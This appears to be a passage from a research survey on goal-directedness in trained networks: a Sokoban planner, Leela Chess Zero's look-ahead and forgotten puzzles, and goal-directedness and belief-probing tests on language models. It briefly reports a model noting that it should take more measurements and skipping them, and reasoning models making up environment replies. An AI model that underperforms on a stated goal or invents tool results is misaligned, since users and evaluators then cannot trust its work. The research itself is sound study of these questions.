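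Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues edited single steps of the plan in much harder levels. They could send a box in at least one new direction in 82.5% of cases, but the average edit worked only 49.3% of the time. The network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously trap a box. When they stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

### How a path grows

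The probes showed where the plan is, but not how the network constructs it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels and the kernels that connect them. They found that 59 of the channels, which they call path channels, hold parts of future paths. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box is on that square.

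Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a corridor and the target is square 7. The kernels that process the picture first activate the "box right" channel near the box and just before the target. Another kernel then copies the activation forward from square 2 to square 3 and then square 4, while a different one copies it backward from square 6, where the last push must begin, to square 5. Once these meet, the channel marks every square that the agent has to push the box from.

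Separate kernels let paths turn by passing activation from one direction's channels to another's, for example from "box down" to "box right". They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, so paths mostly turn where they can't continue straight. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues regard the extension kernels as a transition model (a model of how each action changes the position), because activating the next square to the right encodes that a push to the right moves the box there.

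Walls, boxes and targets add negative values that stop a path from growing past them. These values also let the network abandon a dead end. In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue upward or turn. The straight-line kernels were stronger, so the path went up, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. A large negative value appeared there and spread back along the path, one square at a time, until it weakened the upward choice at the junction. The other branch then became active and joined the path coming from the box.

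When the experimenters made the values at the final wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit in 512 levels, at places where a path had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in channels for the next ten or so moves. The negative values in the channels for nearer moves also have other uses, which may explain the lower figure.

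One of those uses is to choose between routes. If a box could go either down and then right or right and then down, both routes may be active at first. The channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, and the stronger one soon shuts off the weaker (winner-takes-all). When the experimenters removed the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. The channels for distant moves don't compete this way, so the network can store a plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

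The network then copies the boxes' paths into channels for the agent's movement, shifting them to the squares where the agent must stand. These copies grow until they connect the agent to the boxes. A final group of channels selects the next move.

### How much the path channels explain

If the network stores its long-term plan in the path channels, erasing their memory should damage its play more than erasing the memory of other channels. To erase the memory of a group of channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues replaced the group's activations with those the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly selected path channels,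 and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The plan is therefore stored mostly in the path channels, though the others evidently store something useful.

They also edited channels in 10,000 positions to make the agent choose a different move, and compared the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes:

| What the experimenters edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole grid | 99.7% |
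| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels alone | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels alone | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are the least informative about planning because those channels come just before the output and hold little more than the chosen move. The 86.3% score for box-movement channels is more informative. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because the test included positions where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect its choice only when it isn't.

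Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. The explanation also helped fix a failure on levels much larger than those in training, where paths fade before the two ends meet. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the paths by 1.2 let the network solve a family of zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, instead of 15 by 15.

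But 21 channels still have no label, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the agent or an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The study covers only DRC networks, and other architectures may plan differently. *Looped Actor* (2026), for instance, describes a network that reuses its layers in a different way and outperforms DRC(3,3) at Sokoban with fewer parameters.

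### A longer route that connects first

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that the values in the network's path channels do not reflect path length at all, even though training penalizes every step and the agent usually takes a short route. Each update extends a path by about one square, so if two routes start growing together, the shorter one connects first. Competition between directions then eliminates the longer one.

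To separate the effect of a path's length from the effect of which path was completed first, the researchers used a level with a box, a target and two routes, one 7 squares long and the other 13. They wrote both paths into the network's activations before its first move, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both paths then reached the target, but the longer one had a higher activation when it arrived because the straight-line kernels had strengthened it more. The network chose the longer path and deleted the shorter one. When the researchers left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two, the network chose the shorter path.

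An observer who saw only ordinary play would probably infer a step cost. Suppose a utility function assigns V to getting the box to the target and subtracts c for every step, counting one step per square. The short route is then worth V − 7c and the long one V − 13c. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the probability of taking the short route is

P(short) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6βc)).

With c = 0, this is one half. If the agent always takes the short route, any positive c (with a positive β) predicts its choices better, so the best-fitting function penalizes each step. c = 0 would also satisfy the utility-fit criterion, since both routes would then be optimal, but Ng and Russell's rule of picking the reward with the widest margin would favor a positive c.

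This inference follows from the definitions, but it would fail in the edited level. The fitted function predicts the 7-square route, but the network took the 13-square one. The rule "take whichever path connects first, or the stronger one if they tie" predicts the network's choices in both the ordinary and edited levels. The two descriptions agree in normal play because the network begins each level with no paths in memory.

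The fitted step penalty might not come from the reward's 0.1-point penalty per step. Six extra steps subtract 0.6 points, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.97 they also reduce the present value of a 10-point reward by about 1.7 points. Discounting therefore favors quick solutions during training more strongly than the per-step penalty does, and choices between a short and a long route to the same target do little to distinguish the two effects.

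The edited level is one hand-built case, and the network would never have reached that state by itself. One could also object that the experiment gave the network false evidence about length. Suppose someone wants the shorter of two paths up a hill and sends two equally fast runners, one up each path, to see who arrives first. If the runner on the longer path is driven most of the way, the person will choose that path while still wanting the shorter one. The network might similarly use connecting first as evidence that a route is short.

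That reading would be more convincing if some other part of the network represented length and used it to choose routes. The network's second output, the critic, estimates future reward. A probe that used only each channel's average over the grid explained at least 95% of the variation in this estimate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues suspect that the probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on, and the later study suggests that the critic does something similar. So the network has information about the length of its plan. But the training algorithm uses the critic's estimate, while the agent chooses its moves from the other output.

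A system can also prefer short paths without scoring them by length. The maze planner that numbers squares outward from the cheese always finds a shortest path because of the order in which it numbers them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the difference between the network's values and its reward benign, and it does seem benign in normal play.

### Changes the network can see

For the counterfactual criterion, Bush and colleagues give examples of levels in which walls appear or disappear during play, which changes where boxes can be pushed. The network revised its plan in these examples, as a system with the goal of getting boxes onto targets should. The evidence is qualitative, but the network's parameters were frozen, so it adapted without further training.

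Reversed controls would probably be harder. The network's memory could in principle record that its last move went the wrong way, but its kernels, which encode how boxes move, do not change during play.

The picture doesn't show rewards, so the frozen network can't detect a change in the step penalty and would plan the same way if the penalty were removed. Networks trained with a smaller penalty for standing still did behave differently, but they adapted during training. The whole system therefore responds to the step penalty under a counterfactual criterion that includes retraining. The finished network fails a devaluation test for that penalty, though mainly because it can't detect the change.

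### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues write that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They specify "agentic" because other researchers had already argued that some networks built like language models are mesa-optimizers for fitting straight lines to data, which doesn't by itself make them agents. The Sokoban network, by contrast, acts over many steps to change its surroundings.

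The earlier study by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, which shares several authors with the later one, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about search. The researchers defined search as generating multiple complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. They had seen plans change over time, but they had not found two plans represented at once or a mechanism for choosing between them, and they saw no clear pattern when they probed for the value of individual plans.

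The later work supplies much of what was missing. The network can represent two routes for the same box at once, then keep one and drop the other. When a route leads to a dead end, that information propagates back to the junction and changes the choice there. If the routes count as candidates and this process counts as evaluation, the network searches. It usually searches over very few candidates at a time, but Hubinger and colleagues set no minimum number.

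It is reasonable to call what the Sokoban network does a form of search, given the evidence that it represents alternatives, rejects some and backtracks. The case against this is that the network never handles a complete plan as a unit. It processes each box separately, and each square settles on a direction through its own local competition. It also doesn't predict the board each route would produce and compare the boards. But the planner that numbers squares doesn't handle complete plans either, and neither does the network in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an early result from the line of research that led to the Sokoban work.

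The represented objective is harder to find. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues propose that it lies in the path activations, since the network chooses paths with stronger activations. But a path's strength depends on how straight it is, how far it has spread and when it connects, as well as on whether it leads anywhere useful. In search programs, a heuristic determines which options to explore and a value function determines which finished plan to choose. The path activations do both and also store the plan. They guide the choice of route without specifying a target outcome.

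A better candidate is the requirement that a path connect a box to a target without crossing an obstacle. Every part of the path-growing process helps meet this requirement, and it would explain why the network adapts to new walls. But the network seems to meet it through many separate kernels that start, extend and stop paths, and no known component checks whether a finished plan solves the level. In one simple level that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues describe, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. A procedure that scored whole plans by how many boxes end up on targets should reject that plan, though a limited search might not find a better one.

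The researchers' wording on this point has become more cautious. The title of *Interpreting learned search* referred to a transition model and a value function. The abstract of the published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, calls the algorithm "planning-like" and mentions part of a transition model but no value function. The slides for the conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, still present the network as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but describe one of the identified parts as only "sort of a value function".

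The network is a mesa-optimizer that tries to connect boxes to targets if the search criterion is read loosely, so that an objective can be implicit in the rules for extending and pruning paths. If the criterion instead requires a distinct representation that scores outcomes, the network is a planner whose objective nobody has located. Editing the goal itself could help decide between these readings, but most of the reported interventions changed moves, paths or the signals from walls. If an experimenter changed what the network treats as a target, and the same kernels then built sensible plans for pushing boxes there, the objective would look much more like a separate component that the network uses in planning.

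## A chess network that finds the winning move and plays another

Unlike the Sokoban network, which learned to plan from reward alone, the network in the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned by copying the results of a search. This makes it a real example of a hard case for the search criterion. Researchers have found signs of planning inside it, as well as thousands of positions in which the network ranks the winning move first at an intermediate layer but plays a different one.

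### Learning from the move counts of a search

Leela's network takes in a chess position and has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head estimates how likely the player to move is to win, draw or lose. The engine uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

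Q + c·P·√T / (1 + N)

until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the policy head's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c controls how much the search explores. The network then evaluates the new position, and the result updates the averages along the path. A move with a high P gets early attention, but it keeps getting visits only if its results are good. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

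The visit counts also train the policy head. If a search tries three moves 600, 300 and 100 times, training pushes their probabilities toward 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the version researchers have studied most learned from searches run by an earlier Leela network. The base objective for its policy head is therefore to match the visit counts from those searches, and winning matters only indirectly, because the search favors moves that lead to wins.

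### Strong chess without explicit search

The policy head can also play by itself, if the engine skips the search and makes the most probable move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament in which a Leela policy head earned a rating of 2292 this way. With 400 search steps per move, Leela reached 2858. (On the usual scale, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%.)

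Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, with 270 million parameters, to predict how Stockfish, a search-based engine, would evaluate each move. The network played the move with the best predicted evaluation and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorization cannot explain this rating, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Such a network might have learned a huge collection of rules of thumb, or it might look ahead internally.

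### Signs of look-ahead

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words. Each square has its own activations in each of the 15 layers, and each layer has 24 attention heads that move information between squares. Having separate activations for each square makes the network unusually easy to study, because information about a move tends to be in the activations of the square where the piece would land.

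Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy head solves and a much weaker network does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information stored at h4, where nothing happens until the third move. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move.)

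They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and layer at a time. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

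One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move's landing square. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the entry that links the two landing squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

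Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in these experiments and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also seems to carry it back from the fifth. Cruz could not determine whether these results reflect planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

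### Reading a policy from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to examine what happens to a solution as it passes through the network. This technique shows what the network would play if it stopped early. To read a policy after a given layer, they switched off everything that later layers would add, kept the later rescaling steps, and passed the result to the ordinary policy head. They did not train anything to do this, so the readings could not come from a decoder that had learned chess by itself.

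The policies read from the network's layers play recognizable chess. Sandmann and colleagues entered them in a tournament, where the policy read from the input alone had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after the second-to-last layer and 2268 at the output. The solution to one puzzle is a knight sacrifice. Successive layers favored queen moves, captures, checks and a rook move before the output gave the sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

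A reading still shows only what the network would have played under an artificial change, not a decision that it made and then reversed. Early layers also favor captures and checks in general, so they will sometimes favor a winning capture just because it is a capture.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the network ranks the correct first move highest after some intermediate layer but not at the output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move was played.

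In one forgotten puzzle, the player can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate on the next turn. Every other move loses. The capture is the most probable move from the first layer onward, with a probability of 88.3% after layer 12. That probability falls to 30.6% after the second-to-last layer and 5.8% at the output, where the most probable move is a queen retreat at 37.0%.

In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. The change often happens very late. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the network still ranks the correct move first just before the final layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately after the last exchange of information between squares.

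Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to find out whether look-ahead had failed. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their test, look-ahead affected the correct move's probability in 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for patching.

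Showing that look-ahead made the correct move the favorite in the first place is harder. The test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the favorite after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the attention entry that Jenner and colleagues had identified made the correct move lose its place as favorite in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% for cutting the strongest other entry in the same head. Also cutting a backup entry in another head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. These results are lower bounds on the effect of look-ahead because information can take other routes, but some forgotten solutions may owe little to look-ahead.

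Four other Leela networks also forget puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested the causes in only one network.

### Steering away from safe play

The researchers suspected that late layers favor safe moves. To test this, they used an old version of Stockfish that scores positions on concepts such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much an average move from each layer's policy would change each score. Moves from the early and middle layers tended toward attack, while moves from the late layers increasingly protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

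They then calculated which change in the activations would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, averaging over 10,000 positions from ordinary games. Shifting the second-to-last layer's activations in the opposite direction recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the setting. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed.

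The push may work partly by promoting captures and checks, which most solutions begin with. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts more closely tied to such moves tended to steer better. But three of their four safety-related concepts worked better than this tie predicted, and random pushes worked much less well. The intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it must do more than bring out answers the network had already found. The result is good evidence that a tendency toward safe play contributes to the mistakes, though Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements it.

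### Three answers about the network's aim

These studies measured moves, probabilities and the effects of interventions. Applying the utility-fit criterion to their findings gives different goals depending on which part of the network one examines.

The look-ahead evidence suggests that the network aims to win, since it tracks the moves that lead to a win, but its output suggests some preference for safety. If the utility of a move is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, as the value head estimates them after the move, then the queen capture in the puzzle is worth 0.998 and the retreat −0.986. Under the maximum-entropy formula, any positive β makes the capture more likely, yet the network gives the retreat over six times the capture's probability. To fit this, the retreat needs a safety bonus of more than 1.98, almost the whole difference between a certain win and a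 certain loss.

A bonus that large for every quiet move would rule out nearly all sacrifices, but 26% of the puzzles the network solves in the general collection involve one. A fitted preference for safety would therefore have to vary with the position, much as the value of cheese varied for the maze network. Alternatively, the researcher could allow for mistaken beliefs and say that the network wants to win but misjudges the capture.

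The value head supports a third answer. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues obtained these ratings by making each move on the board and running the network again, so the ratings don't show that the network recognizes the winning move before it chooses another. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average win probability of 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the correct move. The 21.6% is close to the 23.0% obtained by averaging the later ratings, weighted by the policy's probability of making each move. The value head therefore seems to predict results under the policy's own play, including its mistakes.

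Under the prediction criterion, "it plays to win" predicts the network's moves well overall but poorly in forgotten puzzles, which are failures by definition. Adding a preference for safe moves helps predict where the failures occur, since 57% of forgotten puzzles in the general collection involve a sacrifice, about twice the share among solved ones. Nobody has compared either hypothesis with a good description that mentions no goals. The obvious candidate, "it copies the search's visit counts", also fails in the forgotten puzzles.

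### Changed positions and changed rules

A small change to a chess position can change what a move achieves, and the network can detect this. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example from a later network. That network pushes a pawn to trap White's rook when White has a pawn on b2, but not when the b2 pawn is missing. Under the counterfactual criterion, a system with a goal should behave this way, although a detailed enough set of rules of thumb could produce the same behavior.

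In forgotten puzzles, disrupting information about the third move lowers the correct move's probability, so the network is sensitive to what the correct move leads to. This sensitivity shows up only in the probabilities, because it isn't strong enough to make the network play the correct move.

Changing the rules would be a stronger test. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different network to copy Stockfish's moves and tested it on variants of chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, its choice in the starting position was among Stockfish's ten best moves 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% in ordinary positions. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture everything instead of giving checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues report that the network adapts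 its strategy to the variants in basic ways but plays worse than programs with explicit search. However, its input doesn't include the new aim in Horde, so bad play there could result from that missing information.

### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Leela's network meets part of the search criterion. It represents future moves, and Cruz's results suggest that it sometimes represents two lines at once. But nobody has found an objective that it uses to choose between them. The policy head does not receive the value head's output, so the value head is not an obvious candidate, though the layers the two heads share could compute something similar.

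In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead in Leela's network can support one move while a late layer promotes another. Look-ahead is therefore at most one influence on the choice, and even a complete description of the look-ahead mechanism would not predict the network's moves in these positions. This differs from a planner with a wrong map, which still makes the move its search selects.

### Imperfect competence

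Someone could reply that the network wants to win but is not good enough at chess, since people who want to win also overlook sacrifices.

Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the network was accurately imitating a training search that itself favored cautious moves. They ran that search on every forgotten puzzle with its original settings. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably did not occur in training, but if they had, the base objective would have favored the correct move. The network's move is therefore an error by the standard of its own training.

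In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the policy read from the second-to-last layer is closer to the training target than the output is. The researchers selected these puzzles because the output is wrong, so this result alone doesn't show that the last layer is harmful. The earlier policy is closer in only 7.3% of solved puzzles, and the last layer adds about 600 rating points overall.

The evidence does count against the simplest version of the reply, in which the network overlooks the winning line. Information about that line is present and affects the probabilities, but the network weighs it wrongly against other considerations. Still, a player who only wanted to win might also distrust a shaky calculation that favored giving up the queen, since safe moves usually turn out better. If the network is like that player, its preference for safe moves is a belief about which moves win. The preference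 could instead be a separate tendency left over from training, like the maze network's tendency to head for the corner.

Steering might make the network bolder by weakening a preference for safety or by weakening a belief that the opponent's threats are dangerous, so its effect does not distinguish between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the moves alone cannot distinguish between them either. "Imperfect competence" is a reasonable description of the forgotten puzzles only if we already assume that the network's goal is to win.

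### The network and the engine

So far, this section has considered only the policy network. Leela normally plays with search, which corrects most of these mistakes. In the puzzle with the queen capture, the policy head gives the capture a low probability, so the search takes longer to try it. Once it does, the value head outputs an almost certain win, Q rises to nearly 1, and the formula directs most later visits to that move.

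Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on all the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions it could evaluate. They also tried a version that took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer:

| Positions evaluated | Correct first move, normal policy | Correct first move, second-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
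| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the move the policy head ranks highest, so the normal version fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. When it searches 2,048, the last layer's bias toward safe moves hardly affects which move the engine chooses and mainly makes the search take longer.

The verdicts change along with the moves. An observer would have little reason to attribute a preference for safety to the engine when it searches 2,048 positions, because its first moves in these puzzles nearly always serve the aim of winning. The engine also meets the search criterion by design, because it generates continuations, scores them by their predicted results and selects a move accordingly. It also has a separate component that specifies part of its objective, since the search program scores checkmates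 and draws by the rules, without using the network. Changing those rules would change which final results the search selects for, but the network's estimates would still be those for ordinary chess.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested an intermediate system that used Leela's value head to search one move deep, trying every legal move and choosing the one that left the opponent worst off. It solved 95.9% of their puzzles, compared with 88.6% for the policy head alone and 99.6% for the engine with 400 search steps. Deciding which part of a system counts as the agent is a problem for all four criteria, and for Leela the choice determines whether there is any preference for safe moves to explain.

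## A language model in a grid world: wrong moves that fit its own beliefs

The forgotten chess puzzles don't show whether Leela's network has a goal besides winning or misjudges which moves win. Any system's failure at a task raises a similar question. Suppose a mouse turns left when the cheese is on its right. It may not want the cheese, it may be unable to work out the route, or it may believe the cheese is on the left. A score such as MEG goes down in all three cases because it compares the mouse's moves with the cheese's real position. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in language models by measuring ability on its own and by decoding what a model represents about its surroundings.

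### Measuring ability first

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score),

where the full-ability score is what the model would get on average if it made full use of its relevant abilities. A model that does as well as it can has a GD of 1, even if it does badly.

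To estimate the full-ability score, the experimenters split a task into subtasks. In one task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the experimenters record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

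Two blocks chosen at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm. The model's GD is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. The 0.2 cm between 16.8 and 17 doesn't lower the model's GD, because it reflects limited ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others that involved building two towers of similar height. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without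 taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its score, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

A low GD might still reflect an inability to combine skills. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), a small Llama 3 model failed 20% to 100% of combined problems, depending on the task, even though it could solve every step separately. This explanation is less likely for the block tasks, because Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that it nearly always contained a workable approach. The models may also have been pursuing another goal, such as keeping their answers short, which they could have learned in training. GD measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

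There seem to be no published GD scores for newer models. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but the models often made up the environment's replies, which prevented systematic testing. The discussion post *GDM paper* points out that the best scores were already above 95%, so these tasks could hardly show whether later models are more goal-directed. It adds that the method needs tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks.

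### A maze written as text

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues focus on mistaken beliefs. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt contains a grid of symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's position, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model writes out some reasoning, chooses up, down, left or right, and receives the updated grid.

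The grids had five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an empty room (density 0) to a maze without loops (density 1). Each combination had ten random grids, with ten runs on each grid. A move counted as right if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. The share of right moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. More capable models can plan far better. According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), the best ones produce valid plans of several hundred steps.

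Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. A model that relied on a habit such as heading for the top right would probably have done worse on some of the altered grids, as the cheese network does when the cheese is far from its usual corner.

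Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random non-optimal move would have led toward the key. For example, if the key and the goal are in opposite directions, most non-optimal moves will approach the key.

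Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. This association could be a second goal of collecting keys, like the maze network's pull toward the corner. It could also be a mistaken belief that the key will be useful, especially since the prompt explained how keys open doors.

### Decoding a map from activations

To find out what the model believed about a grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens (pieces of text) of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether that square was a wall, open, the goal or the model's own position. Applying the probe to every square produces a complete map.

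A nonlinear probe, which can combine activations in complicated ways, correctly identified about 69% to 75% of squares, depending on the size of the grid. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, identified between 20% and 39%. Either the model stores the map in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or the nonlinear probe computes part of the map itself.

The decoded maps are blurred. The probe usually labels the goal's true square correctly, but it also labels neighboring squares as the goal. To get single positions for the goal and the model, Arghal and colleagues took the square with the highest probability for each. On the largest grids, this identified each exact square at most 40% of the time, but the average error was less than two squares.

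They then calculated the shortest paths on each decoded map and checked the model's moves against them. On average across grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

Suppose the model is in an open room and the goal is two squares to its right. The only correct move is right, but the model goes up, which leaves it three steps from the goal instead of two. Now suppose the decoded map shows the goal one square higher than it really is. On that map the goal is two squares to the right and one up, so going up first is as good as going right first. An observer who trusted the map would therefore conclude that the model was trying to reach the goal and had misplaced it by one square.

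### How far the map can be trusted

The same example shows that a wrong move can fit the map by luck. There are three wrong moves on the real grid, and one of them, "up", is right on the decoded map. A model choosing at random among the wrong moves would therefore fit the map a third of the time. Arghal and colleagues give no such baseline for the 57.9%, and the luck involved probably varies with wall density:

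| Wall density | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that are right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

In open grids, two moves are often equally good, while in a maze without loops only one move leads toward the goal. A wrong move is therefore more likely to fit a slightly inaccurate map in an open grid. Mistaken beliefs may explain fewer errors in dense mazes, but some of the fall in the last column could come from this difference.

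A more serious problem is that the model's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. The model must have had information about the grid that the probe missed, so some of the map's errors come from the probe, not the model. This matters for the prediction criterion because the hypothesis that the model wants to reach the goal and sees the grid correctly predicts its moves better overall than the hypothesis that it has the same goal but believes the decoded map, although the latter explains many of its mistakes.

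Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map does worse because it places the goal and the model on one square each, which discards the probe's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for both, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra position gives a move another chance to count as right, so some improvement was inevitable.

The timing is also a problem because the main maps come from activations before the model reasons, and the model can look at the grid again while it reasons. Maps decoded after the reasoning get about 60% of squares right, compared with 75% before. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the activations have more to do with the next move than with the layout.

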